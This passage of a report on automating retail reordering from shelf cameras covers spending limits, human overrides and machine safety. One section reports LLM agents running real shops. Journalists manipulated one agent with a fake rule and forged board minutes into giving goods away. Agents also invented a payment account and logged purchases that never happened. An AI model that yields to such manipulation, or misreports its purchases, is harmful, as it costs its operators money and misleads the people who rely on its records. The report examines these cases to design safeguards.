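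Limits at each store would not catch the yoghurt error, because each store changed only one record and placed a normal-sized order. Head office needs its own limit on how many stores can set the same SKU to zero in a day.

The software can hold an order until the supplier's deadline before making it final. If a camera detects a gap at 9 a.m. and the deadline is 2 p.m., the software can use five more hours of images and sales to decide whether to cancel the order. Holding the order doesn't delay delivery, because the supplier wouldn't act on it before the deadline. The retailer should decide in advance what happens if the evidence is still unclear at 2 p.m. An order for tins can go ahead, while one for fresh soup should lapse unless the probability has reached 80%.

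### Language-model agents that bought real goods

No published trial compares these limits on a shelf-camera system. The closest evidence about giving software real purchasing power comes from a different technology, agents built on large language models. These programs read messages, search the web and decide what to do next. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests such agents, ran or helped to run all of these shops:

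| Shop | Model | Length | Limit on purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's office, phase one (2025) | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | One month | Written instruction about order size |
| Anthropic's offices, phase two (2025) | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Several months | A person checked every purchase |
| Wall Street Journal office, first version (2025) | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | About one week | A person approved every purchase |
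| Wall Street Journal office, second version (2025) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About two weeks | Up to $80 per order without approval |
| Andon Market, San Francisco | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Since April 2026 | Budget of $100,000 |
| Andon Café, Stockholm | Google's Gemini | Since April 2026 | Budget of about $21,000 |

In phase one of Project Vend, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let an agent called Claudius run a small shop from a refrigerator in its San Francisco office. The trial lasted a month, according to The Decoder. Claudius chose the products, set the prices and asked Andon Labs to restock the shelves. Its instructions, quoted by the software developer Willison in *Project Vend*, told it that the storage space held about 30 of each product and that it should not order "excessively larger" amounts.

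Claudius detected low stock and ordered more. It lost money mainly through its prices, which a limit on order size would not have controlled. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's largest single loss came from buying many cubes and selling them for less than it had paid. Claudius also told customers to send money to a payment account it had made up, and it handed out discount codes. It announced an end to the discounts but brought them back within days.

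Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that in the project's second phase, the business largely eliminated loss-making weeks as it expanded to New York and London. The agent, Claudius, could now see what it had paid for each item and collect a customer's money before ordering. It had no access to a payment system, so a person had to check each purchase. Anthropic found that one of the most effective changes was making the agent follow a set procedure and look up prices and delivery times before answering a request.

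A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but it tripled refunds, doubled store credits, and approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents also accepted a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price, until an employee told them that American law bans such contracts. Anthropic points out that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots. A second copy of a shelf model is a poor check on the first for the same reason.

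The effects of these changes are hard to separate because Anthropic changed the model, tools and instructions during the same period, and the employees had also begun to tire of asking for discounts.

The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes three weeks in which nearly 70 journalists tried to outwit Claudius, the AI running the machine. One exchanged more than 140 messages with it and persuaded it to make everything free for two hours. Another cited a fake company rule, and Claudius cut all its prices to zero. The shop also acquired a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, which it gave away, and ended up with a loss of more than $1,000.

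All this happened in the first version, where a person had to approve every purchase. That rule did not prevent the PlayStation purchase, and it did not cover prices. In the second version, Claudius could spend up to $80 on an order, and another agent acting as chief executive supervised it. A journalist then produced forged minutes of a board meeting. Claudius thought they were probably fraudulent, but its supervisor eventually accepted them, and everything became free again. A spending limit can cap the cost of each purchase, but it can't protect revenue if the same agent controls the prices.

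For a conference in June 2026, about 25 Fortune journalists gave orders to another Andon Labs agent, Vendo. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Vendo rejected a forged letter on hotel stationery. But while handling dozens of simultaneous requests, it recorded items as bought when they weren't, a purchasing error similar to phantom inventory. It then ordered everything the night before the event, and the goods arrived just in time.

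Luna, the AI agent running Andon Market in San Francisco, had a corporate card, a three-year lease and instructions to make a profit. Early on it ordered too many candles, according to the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026), and KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* mentions large unnecessary orders. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shop had still made no profit by August and that Luna had forgotten an attendance policy it wrote. In September its funds were down to $60,000, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

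The clearest ordering failures come from Mona, the AI agent that runs Andon Café in Stockholm. *The barista is human* (Brooks, 2026) reports that Mona ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* also reports an order of 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, and ten orders to one supplier within 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees. Mona also missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to place expensive emergency orders.

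Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told Brooks that the likely cause was the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can process at once. When earlier orders dropped out of the window, Mona could no longer take them into account. The ordinary reorder rule avoids this mistake because a database tracks the units on order.

Simple limits would have blocked several of these purchases. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that customers made fewer than ten purchases on most days. At ten purchases a day and one napkin each, 6,000 napkins would last 600 days, so even a cap of three months' supply would have blocked the order. A limit of one order per supplier per day would have stopped most of the ten deliveries. Neither limit would have blocked the order for 120 eggs, because that is a reasonable quantity for a café that can cook them.

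Mistakes also cause trouble for people outside the café. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona sending suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change an order. Willison argues that a person should approve any outgoing action that affects others. A delay before orders reached suppliers would also have let Mona correct some mistakes without bothering anyone.

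### How a shelf model differs from an agent

These trials don't estimate how often a camera system would order wrongly. A shelf model chooses from a fixed set of answers, such as "empty" or "stocked", and a separate rule calculates the order. The model can't be persuaded by a forged letter or decide to start selling tungsten cubes. An agent can make a new kind of mistake at any time, so it is much harder to list in advance what needs a limit. Stronger language models have come out since most of these trials and may make fewer errors.

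A shelf model's errors are narrower than an agent's, but they can repeat every hour in every store. Operators can compare the model's scores with thousands of checked shelves, but an agent running one café makes too few similar purchases to test this way. Caps, hourly limits and delays work for both because they apply to orders regardless of what produced them.

Retailers may also combine the two technologies by having an agent decide how to respond to images from the shop floor. Luna already does this on a small scale. IEEE Spectrum, as quoted by Slashdot, reports that the agent repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in the photographs for a loose coaster and asked an employee to remove it. The cover, which is built into the floor, stayed in place because Luna could only ask for its removal.

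## Deciding what people check and when they may overrule

If the software may only propose an action, a person has to decide on it. Even when it acts alone, someone needs to be able to stop it. An override is a person's change to, or cancellation of, an action that the system proposed or started. It helps only if the person knows something the software doesn't and has enough time to use it. Both depend on where the person is in the process:

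| Design | What the person may know that the model doesn't | Time for each decision |
|---|---|---|
| A manager approves every action | Goods still on the loading dock, a local event, a planned promotion | Often seconds, because there are so many |
| A manager reviews exceptions | The same | A few minutes |
| A manager can cancel an action | The same | Until the supplier's deadline, if the manager looks at all |
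| A remote reviewer checks the images | That a dark patch is a shadow, or that an unfamiliar lid is new packaging | Seconds to a minute |
| The worker at the shelf checks | What is behind the front row, in the backroom and in other displays | A few minutes, on a trip that is usually necessary anyway |

Staff need the same knowledge to approve an order as to decide whether to cancel it. But if nobody looks at the order on a busy day, it lapses if it needed approval, which suits fresh food, and goes out if staff only had the right to cancel it, which suits tinned food.

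Reviewing exceptions works only if the software picks the right ones. It usually picks detections with low confidence scores, but the model may give a very high score to a mistake, such as the yoghurt with the new lid, and the reviewer would never see it. Adding a random 2% of all alarms to the queue would help catch such mistakes. In a scan with 1,373 alarms, that is about 27 extra checks.

One remote reviewer can serve many stores, but works from the same pictures as the model. The reviewer can therefore catch false alarms, but can't prevent a false stock count of zero when there is stock in the backroom, which the pictures don't show.

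The worker at the shelf has the best information, but an app whose only button is "done" doesn't record whether the worker filled the gap from the backroom, found the product in another display, found none at all, or arrived at a full shelf. Each of these outcomes calls for a different correction, and a worker can choose among four buttons in a few seconds.

### How many hours the checks take

The 1,373 alarms come from the earlier example of one scan of 20,000 shelf positions, and 380 of them are false. At one minute each, checking them all takes almost 23 hours, or about a full working day for three people. A chain with 500 such stores would need about 1,430 full-time reviewers to check one scan per store each day.

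Most stores will have to leave most alarms unchecked. Suppose shelf-filling tasks go straight to employees, and a manager checks only fresh-food orders and changes that set a stock record to zero, a total of 150 a day. At a minute each, these checks take two and a half hours. If all 150 arrive by 9 a.m. and the supplier's deadline is 2 p.m., the manager can spend at most two minutes on each, even with no other work to do.

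Whether a check is worth a minute depends on the action. Suppose an alarm has a 72% chance of being right, and a reviewer rejects 90% of false alarms but also 5% of real ones. With the costs used earlier to set the software's thresholds, the expected cost of mistakes per alarm is:

| Action | Best choice without a check | With a check | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send someone to the shelf | Send them: 28p | 24p | 4p |
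| Order fresh soup | Don't order: £7.20 | £1.48 | £5.72 |

At £12 an hour, a one-minute check costs 20p. It saves many times that on the soup order but loses money on the shelf task. The soup figure is optimistic because it leaves out the chance that there is soup in the backroom.

### Amazon's remote reviewers

Amazon's Just Walk Out is the best-known case of people checking shop cameras remotely. It charges customers rather than ordering stock, but its reviewers face a similar problem. According to Amazon (2024), cameras and other sensors detect when a shopper's hand touches a product, and the software adds the item to a virtual cart. The shopper leaves without paying at a till and later gets a receipt.

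Dilip Kumar, a co-inventor of Amazon's Just Walk Out system, described what its staff do in an interview with Del Rey (2024), *Amazon’s co-inventor of ‘Just Walk Out’ tech*. When the software's confidence falls below a threshold, a person may verify what the shopper took. Staff also study cases close to the threshold to learn why confidence was low. They check a small sample of videos to measure accuracy, because "the system that is generating the output can't audit itself". They also label footage to train the models.

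The amount of this work is in dispute. Wayt reported on the system's troubles in *How Amazon's Big Bet on 'Just Walk Out' Stumbled* (The Information, May 2023). Retail Insight Network quotes his figure of about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales in mid-2022, which is 14 to 35 times the internal target of 20 to 50. Wayt later wrote in The Information that more than 1,000 people in India labelled footage and double-checked some transactions as part of their jobs. Amazon disputed the number but confirmed that people did both kinds of work.

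The story spread widely in April 2024, often as a claim that workers in India were watching shoppers live. Amazon replied that its staff label data and don't watch live video to generate receipts. Kumar told Del Rey that people review only a small share of receipts, but he wouldn't give the percentage. He said 700 in 1,000 sounded high and probably combined different kinds of work. In the early days of the large stores, staff had labelled a significant portion of transactions, but not while the receipts were being prepared.

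These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggested. A sale can need more than one review, and a review for training can take place long after the customer has the receipt, so Wayt's figure doesn't mean that 70% of receipts waited for a person. Amazon's denial of live viewing doesn't contradict his figure, and the company has not published its own. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* adds that the company could not improve the system as fast as it had expected. The article is from DeepLearning.AI, whose founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board.

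Amazon removed Just Walk Out from 28 Amazon Fresh and two Whole Foods stores in the United States that spring. Retail Insight Network attributes the removal to the labour of labelling. Kumar said that people doing a large weekly shop wanted to see a running total, and an Amazon spokesman said that planned changes to layouts and product ranges would have required significant retraining. The spokesman's point is more useful for planning a review team, because a store that keeps changing will keep producing low-confidence cases. A retailer therefore shouldn't budget as if reviewers will soon have little to do.

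In January 2026, Amazon announced that it would close its Amazon Go and Amazon Fresh shops, saying it had not found the right economic model for expanding them. VendingMarketWatch's *What Amazon’s store closures may signal for unattended retail* reports that most closed by 1 February, while those in California stayed open longer to meet state rules. Amazon says that more than 360 locations run by other companies use the shops' technology, up from about 140 in April 2024, and that breakrooms in more than 40 of its own fulfilment centres use it too. New sites are still opening, including one at a technical college in Washington state that 365 Retail Markets (2026) announced in September 2026. The sites are mostly small shops with a limited range, so there are fewer products to confuse.

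### Automation bias and alarm fatigue

Automation bias is a tendency to accept a machine's answer without properly weighing other evidence. Alarm fatigue is a tendency to ignore alarms after too many false or trivial ones. They damage a review in opposite ways, as three imaginary reviewers of the 1,373 alarms show:

| Reviewer | Real gaps kept | False alarms kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful: rejects 90% of false alarms and 5% of real ones | 943 | 38 | 96% |
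| Trusting: rejects 30% of false alarms and 1% of real ones | 983 | 266 | 79% |
| Tired: dismisses half of all alarms without looking | 497 | 190 | 72% |

The trusting reviewer adds little to what the software would have done alone. The tired reviewer does more harm, because half of the real gaps disappear from the list. A manager who tracked only precision would miss this loss, because precision stays at 72%.

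*The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, the abstract of a 2022 talk, gives evidence of automation bias in store ordering from a field experiment with store managers. The managers followed the program's advice most closely when demand was unstable and its forecasts were worst, which is when their own judgement would have been most valuable. They overrode it more when its forecasts were good, a pattern the abstract calls the compliance trap. It suggests that people rely on the software for hard decisions and on their own judgement for those that seem easy. People reviewing shelf-camera images could make the same mistake by accepting the model's reading of unclear pictures and overruling it on clear ones.

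Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reaches a similar conclusion about public services. People typically defer to automated tools and pay more attention to whatever the tool emphasises, and when they override it, they often make the result worse. Government decisions are very different from stock orders, but the finding is a reason to doubt that a manager's approval makes an order safe.

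Alarm fatigue is harder to distinguish from a shortage of time. In Simbe's trial of the Tally robot, a third of the reported problems were still open after 48 hours, and the cause may have been fatigue, too few staff or a lack of goods to put out. But false alarms must make fatigue worse. After an overnight restock, when only 33% of the alarms in the example are correct, there is a 30% chance that a worker's first three trips of the morning are all pointless.

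The most direct remedy is to send fewer and better alarms. Another is to make approval slightly harder. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists "strategic friction", such as slowing the process down, among ways to prevent automation bias. A review screen could display the question "Is this shelf empty?" before the model's answer, so that the reviewer has to look at the picture. At 20 seconds each, this would add more than seven and a half hours to the 1,373 checks, so it makes sense only for the costlier actions.

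Retailers can also measure the problem by putting cases with known answers into the queue. If a reviewer approves eight of 20 planted false alarms, the best estimate is that they miss 40% of false alarms, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

### What happened when people overruled the software

Researchers have studied overrides in several businesses. They looked at people changing automated ordering, stocking or packing instructions, rather than camera readings.

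Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, analysed orders, shipments and sales for 19,417 product-store combinations in five supermarkets. Managers regularly brought orders forward from busy days to quiet ones. The pattern depended on factors such as case size relative to average sales and available shelf space. Van Donselaar and colleagues concluded that the managers were improving on the replenishment program by allowing for the cost of handling goods in the store and the extra sales from better-stocked shelves, both of which the program ignored.

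The researchers then built a method that learned from the managers' changes and applied them automatically. It spread the work more evenly than the managers did, with about the same amount of stock. The findings come from existing records rather than an experiment, so they are stronger evidence of what the managers did than of the effect of their changes.

A later study of small shops is also favourable to managers. *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores* (Li, Wang and Xu, 2025) compares shops in one chain that received a simple ordering program with shops that did not. The program forecast sales from a moving average, and managers could change its recommendations. Service levels, which measure how reliably products are available, improved by 2.9% without extra stock, and managers spent 36.5% less time on ordering each day. Managers often ordered popular products earlier or in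 larger quantities than the program recommended, and told the researchers they expected a rise in demand that it hadn't yet detected. They tended to delay orders for slow sellers for fear of overstocking. The 2.9% is the combined result of the program and the managers' decisions, so the study doesn't show how the program would have performed alone.

An American car-parts retailer compared its buyers' decisions with those of a program that flagged poorly performing products for removal from stores. The buyers rejected more than half of the program's suggestions. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, the company followed the buyers' decisions in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others, for 12 months and more than 30,000 products. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’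 Discretionary Power*, found that the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

But the buyers' overrides raised profitability by more than 23% for products in their growth stage, which had only recently come on the market. The overall result was negative because most car parts are older products with steady or falling sales, and the program did better with those.

The largest and most recent test of ordering itself took place at a Chinese company with more than 59,000 smart vending machines. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, assigned 553 workers at random to one of three rules:

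| Rule | Effect on stock | Effect on sales |
|---|---|---|
| No overrides | Baseline | Baseline |
| Unlimited overrides | 1.95% lower | 1.19% lower |
| At most two reductions per machine | 1.28% lower | No harm |

The limit preserved about two-thirds of the reduction in stock and avoided the loss of sales. Zhao and colleagues think this is because workers made better choices about which products to reduce when they could reduce only two per machine. Experienced workers gained most from the limit, and it worked best for products in their growth stage and those on which workers had the strongest incentives.

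In the second row, the 1.19% loss of sales matters far more than the 1.95% cut in stock. Suppose a company sells £1 million of goods a week and holds £2 million of stock. Cutting the stock by 1.95% frees £39,000, which saves £9,750 a year if holding stock costs 25% of its value annually. Losing 1.19% of sales at a 30% profit margin costs about £186,000 a year. Unlimited overrides would make sense only if the extra stock were mostly going to waste.

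In Alibaba's warehouses, software tells packers which box to use and what order to pack the items in. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that this made packing slower. Some packers had found a better solution than the software. Others took a larger box because the instructions were too hard to carry out exactly or because they didn't want to follow them.

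Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict which packages the packers would move to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance instead of forbidding the switch. The company randomly assigned orders to the old or new software. Among the targeted packages, the share moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. The packers' choices had contained information about the software's faults, even when an individual choice wasted time.

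### Why the results differ

The people who improved on the software had information that it lacked. Supermarket managers knew how much work a delivery would create. The software had no sales history for a new car part, but the buyers could ask suppliers how the part was selling to dealers, who handle repairs while a car is under warranty. These conversations added little for old parts with years of sales records.

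A person can also know something useful and still make the result worse. Suppose the software's forecast of daily sales is typically off by *s* units and a manager's by *m*, and their errors are independent. The most accurate combination is a weighted average:

weight on the manager's forecast = s² ÷ (s² + m²)

If the software is typically off by 3 units and the manager by 6, the manager's forecast should get a weight of 20%, and the combined forecast is off by about 2.7, slightly better than the software alone. But an override normally replaces the software's number with the manager's, which doubles the error from 3 to 6. For a new product, the software might be off by 12. The manager's forecast should then get a weight of 80%, and replacing the software's number halves the error. This would produce the pattern at the car-parts retailer, where the same buyers helped with new products and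 did harm with old ones.

Limiting overrides reduces the noise in a different way. A vending worker may want to reduce the quantities of ten products on a machine, two because customers have clearly stopped buying them and eight on a hunch. If only two reductions are allowed, the worker will probably use them on the two clear cases. The limit works only if people can tell their knowledge from their hunches, which may be why experienced workers benefited most.

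Incentives also affect how people use overrides. A person who carries the goods may prefer smaller deliveries, and a manager whose bonus depends on keeping waste low may order too little fresh food. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, reports that managers improved forecasts when there was little past data or much uncertainty, and made them worse when they were under pressure from others or had the wrong incentives. A retailer should therefore consider what its staff gain from an override before deciding how many to allow.

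### Fewer overrides or more

Both randomised tests that compared unlimited overrides with none, at the car-parts retailer and the vending company, found that the overrides did harm overall. Some companies have removed overrides for part of their range. Chicago Booth's *Robotic and human buyers* describes algorithms that made final restocking decisions at the Chinese online marketplace Tmall. The algorithms did best with slow-moving products, which freed the human buyers to concentrate on the best sellers.

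The case for more overrides rests partly on rare disasters, which an average over thousands of ordinary decisions can easily hide. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, mentions unsupervised pricing programs that listed a textbook at $23 million and thousands of products at £0.01, which cost some small sellers up to £100,000. A person would have noticed either price at once, but simple price limits would also have blocked both, without relying on anyone to stay alert.

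People are also more willing to use software that they can adjust. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let participants in forecasting tasks rely on either their own forecasts or those of an imperfect algorithm. Participants chose the algorithm considerably more often when they could modify its forecasts, even if only very slightly, and they performed better as a result. If a store forbids every change, staff may work around the system, for example by entering a false stock count to get the order they want. That would be worse than an open override, because the false count stays in the record.

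Override rules for a camera system should distinguish between correcting a fact and correcting a forecast. The evidence against overrides concerns forecasts, such as how many units will sell or which products deserve shelf space. A worker who finds 20 tubs of soup in the backroom fridge is reporting a fact. Workers should be free to report what they find as often as they need to, with a second look when they report a zero. It is reasonable to limit how often they may change the quantity that the software then orders.

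The limit should be looser for new products and for moving an order to a quieter day, because people have done well at both. A limit of two reductions per vending machine doesn't translate directly to a supermarket with 20,000 products, so a chain would have to try several limits in different stores and compare stock, waste and sales. It should also record the reason for each override. If managers keep making the same change for the same reason, it is better to change the ordering rule, as van Donselaar and colleagues did.

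Limits on overrides should not apply to stopping the software when it has gone wrong. If a faulty update drafts 300 orders for products that are already on the shelf, a manager with two overrides left must still be able to cancel all 300 at once.

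## Protecting people from machines that act on sensor readings

Machines that move near people need protection that works without a human decision, even when the edge model is wrong. A manager may have until 2 p.m. to cancel a bad order, but nobody has time to overrule a pallet truck that is half a second from hitting someone.

Engineers call this protection a safety function, meaning a part of the machine's control whose failure would raise the risk of injury. ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), describes the function's purpose as bringing equipment to a safe state or keeping it there. The safe state is the condition in which a machine does least harm after a fault, which for most machines means standing still.

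### A planner and a separate stop

In the usual design, the safety function shares as little as possible with the model. A driverless pallet truck might work like this:

1. An edge model uses camera images and a map to choose a route and a place for the pallet, and sends commands to the motors.
2. A laser scanner near the floor sweeps the area ahead and measures the distance to anything that reflects the beam.
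3. A small safety controller checks whether anything is inside the protective field, a zone around the truck that engineers define in advance.
4. If something is in the field, the controller brakes the truck and cuts the power to its drive motors.

The model can't cancel the stop, because the safety controller takes no instructions from it. The controller also doesn't try to identify the object. A leg, a trolley and a dropped carton all stop the truck, so engineers can test the stop with a few simple shapes instead of thousands of pictures of people.

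Most sites combine several safety functions, because each has gaps:

| Safety function | What triggers it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Laser scanner | An object in the protective field | A person above, below or beside the field |
| Interlock | Someone opening a gate in the fence | Someone who climbs over, or who is still inside when the gate closes |
| Emergency stop | Someone pressing a button | Any danger that nobody notices in time |

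*How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes the death of Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese plant, in 1981. Opening the fence around the robot would have cut its power, but he went over the fence, and the arm crushed him. His colleagues didn't know how to switch the robot off.

Fences are little use where people and machines share the floor, so in a shop or an open warehouse the scanner has to provide most of the protection. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, 2019), a US government article, contrasts traditional caged robots with newer ones designed to work in the same space as people.

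A death in an American warehouse in December 2015 shows how a scanner can stop a vehicle and still fail to protect someone. According to eLCOSH's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018), strips of plastic wrap often tore off pallets, stuck to the vehicles' forks and set off alarms. The worker was probably bending or kneeling under the raised forks to pull a strip away, outside the area the sensor covered. Once the plastic was gone, the system reset itself, and the forks came down on him.

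The scanner had detected the plastic but not the man. Signs on the vehicle warned workers not to stand under the forks, but they didn't prevent his death. The vehicle probably would not have killed him if it had stayed stopped until someone pressed a reset button from a place with a clear view of the forks.

### Performance levels

The standard ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by performance level, from a (lowest) to e (highest). Each level sets a limit on the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour, meaning a failure that leaves the function unable to protect someone:

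| Performance level | Highest permitted rate of dangerous failure | Equivalent for one machine running non-stop |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 10,000 hours | About 1 year |
| b | 1 in 100,000 hours | About 11 years |
| c | 1 in 333,000 hours | About 38 years |
| d | 1 in 1 million hours | About 114 years |
| e | 1 in 10 million hours | About 1,140 years |

The performance level a machine needs depends on how badly it could injure someone, how often people are near it, and whether they could get out of the way. ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, requires performance level d for detecting people. Designers often reach that level with two channels that check each other, so that one broken part can't disable the stop.

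ISO 10218, which has a 2025 edition, covers robot arms. Posch explains that part 1 applies to robot manufacturers and part 2 to complete systems and their installation. The division matters to buyers because a robot that meets part 1 can still be dangerous if the installer puts it in the wrong place.

A performance level is hard to apply to a learned model because the hourly failure rate covers breakdowns in the control system, such as a relay that sticks. If a camera works perfectly but its model doesn't recognise a crouching person, nothing has broken, so the rate doesn't include the mistake.

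Suppose people step in front of a truck ten times an hour and the truck's model has the 99.3% recall that Simbe advertises for shelf conditions. The model would miss someone about once every 14 hours, while level d allows one dangerous failure in a million hours. A real detector would miss fewer people because it takes many images as a person approaches, but its miss rate would have to be about 70,000 times lower to meet level d.

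Proving such a low rate by testing alone takes a very long time. If a system runs for *T* hours without a dangerous failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ *T* per hour. Showing that it is below one per million hours therefore takes three million hours without a dangerous failure, which is 342 years for one truck or 125 days for 1,000 trucks running nonstop. A new version of the model would strictly need a new test. With a simple scanner, engineers can instead calculate most of the failure rate from the known reliability of its parts.

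### How much distance a machine needs

A safety function also has to act early enough. The required separation distance is the distance at which the machine must start to react so that it stops before it reaches the person. One widely used formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work near people, whose contents went into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218:

distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + braking distance + margins

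Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second, the usual assumption for walking. The robot moves at 1.0 metre per second. Its safety function takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot then needs 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres to stop:

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| The person keeps walking until the robot stops | 1.6 × 0.5 | 0.8 |
| The robot keeps moving before it brakes | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.1 |
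| The robot brakes | Measured | 0.2 |
| Margins for an outstretched arm and for measurement errors | Set by the engineer | 0.3 |
| Total | | 1.4 |

More than half of the total comes from the person, not the robot. Someone who runs covers the distance faster than the formula assumes.

Suppose a learned model has to detect the person and this takes another 0.3 seconds, for example because it processes ten images a second and must find the person in three in a row before it reacts. The person and the robot both keep moving during that time, which adds (1.6 + 1.0) × 0.3 = 0.78 metres and brings the total to 2.18 metres. Waiting for more images is a sensible way to avoid a bad soup order, but here it increases the required distance by more than half.

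Speed has an even larger effect. If the brakes always slow the robot at the same rate, doubling its speed doubles the stopping time and quadruples the braking distance:

| Robot's speed | Distance without the model's delay | Distance with the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 metres per second | 0.88 m | 1.51 m |
| 1.0 metre per second | 1.40 m | 2.18 m |
| 2.0 metres per second | 2.74 m | 3.82 m |

A robot with the slower detector would therefore have to run at about half speed to keep the required distance roughly the same. Many vehicles handle the trade-off with two zones, an outer one in which they slow down and an inner one in which they stop. Engineers should measure the braking distance with the heaviest load the machine will carry, because an empty truck stops sooner than a full one.

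The separate design avoids most of this problem. The planning model can take a second to choose a route, because the distance depends only on how quickly the scanner and brakes respond.

### When stopping is dangerous

In May 2024, the emergency stop engaged on a powered truck in Colorado, and the operator fell and fractured his hip, according to RecallCheck's *Medline Industries Distribution Center*, which republishes data from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). RecallCheck's *USPS Airmail Facility* reports that three months later a truck at a postal facility in Missouri malfunctioned and stopped suddenly, and the employee driving it also broke a hip.

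Neither account includes the cause of the stop, so these cases are evidence about hard braking rather than about faulty sensors. Both vehicles had a person on board, but a driverless truck that brakes hard can still throw its load. A robot arm that loses power may drop what it is holding, or its brakes may lock while it is pressing someone against a conveyor.

Designers can choose among three types of stop:

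| Type of stop | What happens | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | The power goes off at once | A light machine with nothing to drop |
| Controlled | The motors slow the machine smoothly, then the power goes off | A truck with a rider or a tall load |
| Powered hold | The machine stops, but its motors keep it in position | An arm or lift that would otherwise sink |

A gentler stop takes longer, so it requires a larger separation distance. A machine held in place with its motors powered also needs its own monitoring, because it can start again.

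The right response depends on what the machine is doing at the time. An arm with an empty gripper can stop where it is, while one holding a heavy crate over a walkway may have to put it down first. In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) argues that automation teams must define approved exit states for autonomous robots, so that withdrawing a robot's permission to act triggers the correct response. Teams need to plan for a lost network connection in the same way. Staff also need to know how to free someone pinned by a stopped machine, because pressing the emergency stop won't move the machine away.

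### Ford, 1979

The accident closest to this subject killed Robert Williams, a Ford employee working in an automated parts storage area. According to the Michigan Court of Appeals in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987), he entered its third level to investigate a malfunction, and a transfer vehicle struck him from behind and crushed him. The court gives the date as 26 January 1979, but most other accounts give 25 January.

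Accounts differ on why he went in. Posch writes that he was fetching parts by hand because of a problem with the automated inventory system. IBTimes UK's *A One-Ton Ford Robot Crushed a Man then Kept Working Over Him* reports that he went to check the stock after a robot produced conflicting inventory figures. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* reports that he went in because the robot was too slow. The court's version is the most reliable and is consistent with either of the first two accounts.

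A jury awarded his estate $10 million against Litton, the company that designed and made the system. His family argued the machine had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. Litton later settled for less without admitting negligence, then tried to recover the money from Ford, claiming Ford had promised to train its employees and keep them out of the storage area unless the lockout system was on. Lockout means cutting off a machine's power and securing the switch, usually with a padlock, so that nobody can start the machine while someone is working on it.

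In *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989), the Michigan Supreme Court rejected Litton's claim against Ford because Ford had not expressly agreed to cover Litton's losses and the case against Litton was about Litton's own fault. The court therefore didn't have to decide whether Ford had broken its promises. For a company that sells or installs these machines, a customer's promise to keep people out may not protect it from a claim over an unsafe design.

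### A software change in 2019

On 24 May 2019, an employee in the United States was labeling pallets of tile beside an automated guided vehicle. According to OSHA's summary, reproduced in The Machine Record's *Employee Dislocates And Fractures Hip When Pinned By AGV*, the vehicle's software had previously excluded the area where she was working, but someone changed it to mark the area as "free". The vehicle then put down a pallet of tile there and pinned her between two pallets. A coworker pressed the emergency stop at the back of the vehicle, but it failed. She dislocated and fractured her hip.

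The vehicle followed its instructions correctly. A setting in the planning software had protected the woman by keeping the vehicle out of her work area, until a single edit removed it. Changes to a setting that keeps a vehicle away from people need to be controlled as strictly as changes to the scanner and brakes.

The summary doesn't explain why the emergency stop failed or why no sensor detected the employee. A scanner that faces the direction of travel may not cover the space beside or behind a load. The case resembles a shelf-camera error because the software treated an occupied place as empty.

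### Goseong, 2023

On the evening of 7 November 2023, a robot killed a man in his 40s at a bell pepper packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. The robot lifted boxes and placed them on pallets. The man worked for a robotics company and was checking whether the robot's sensor worked properly.

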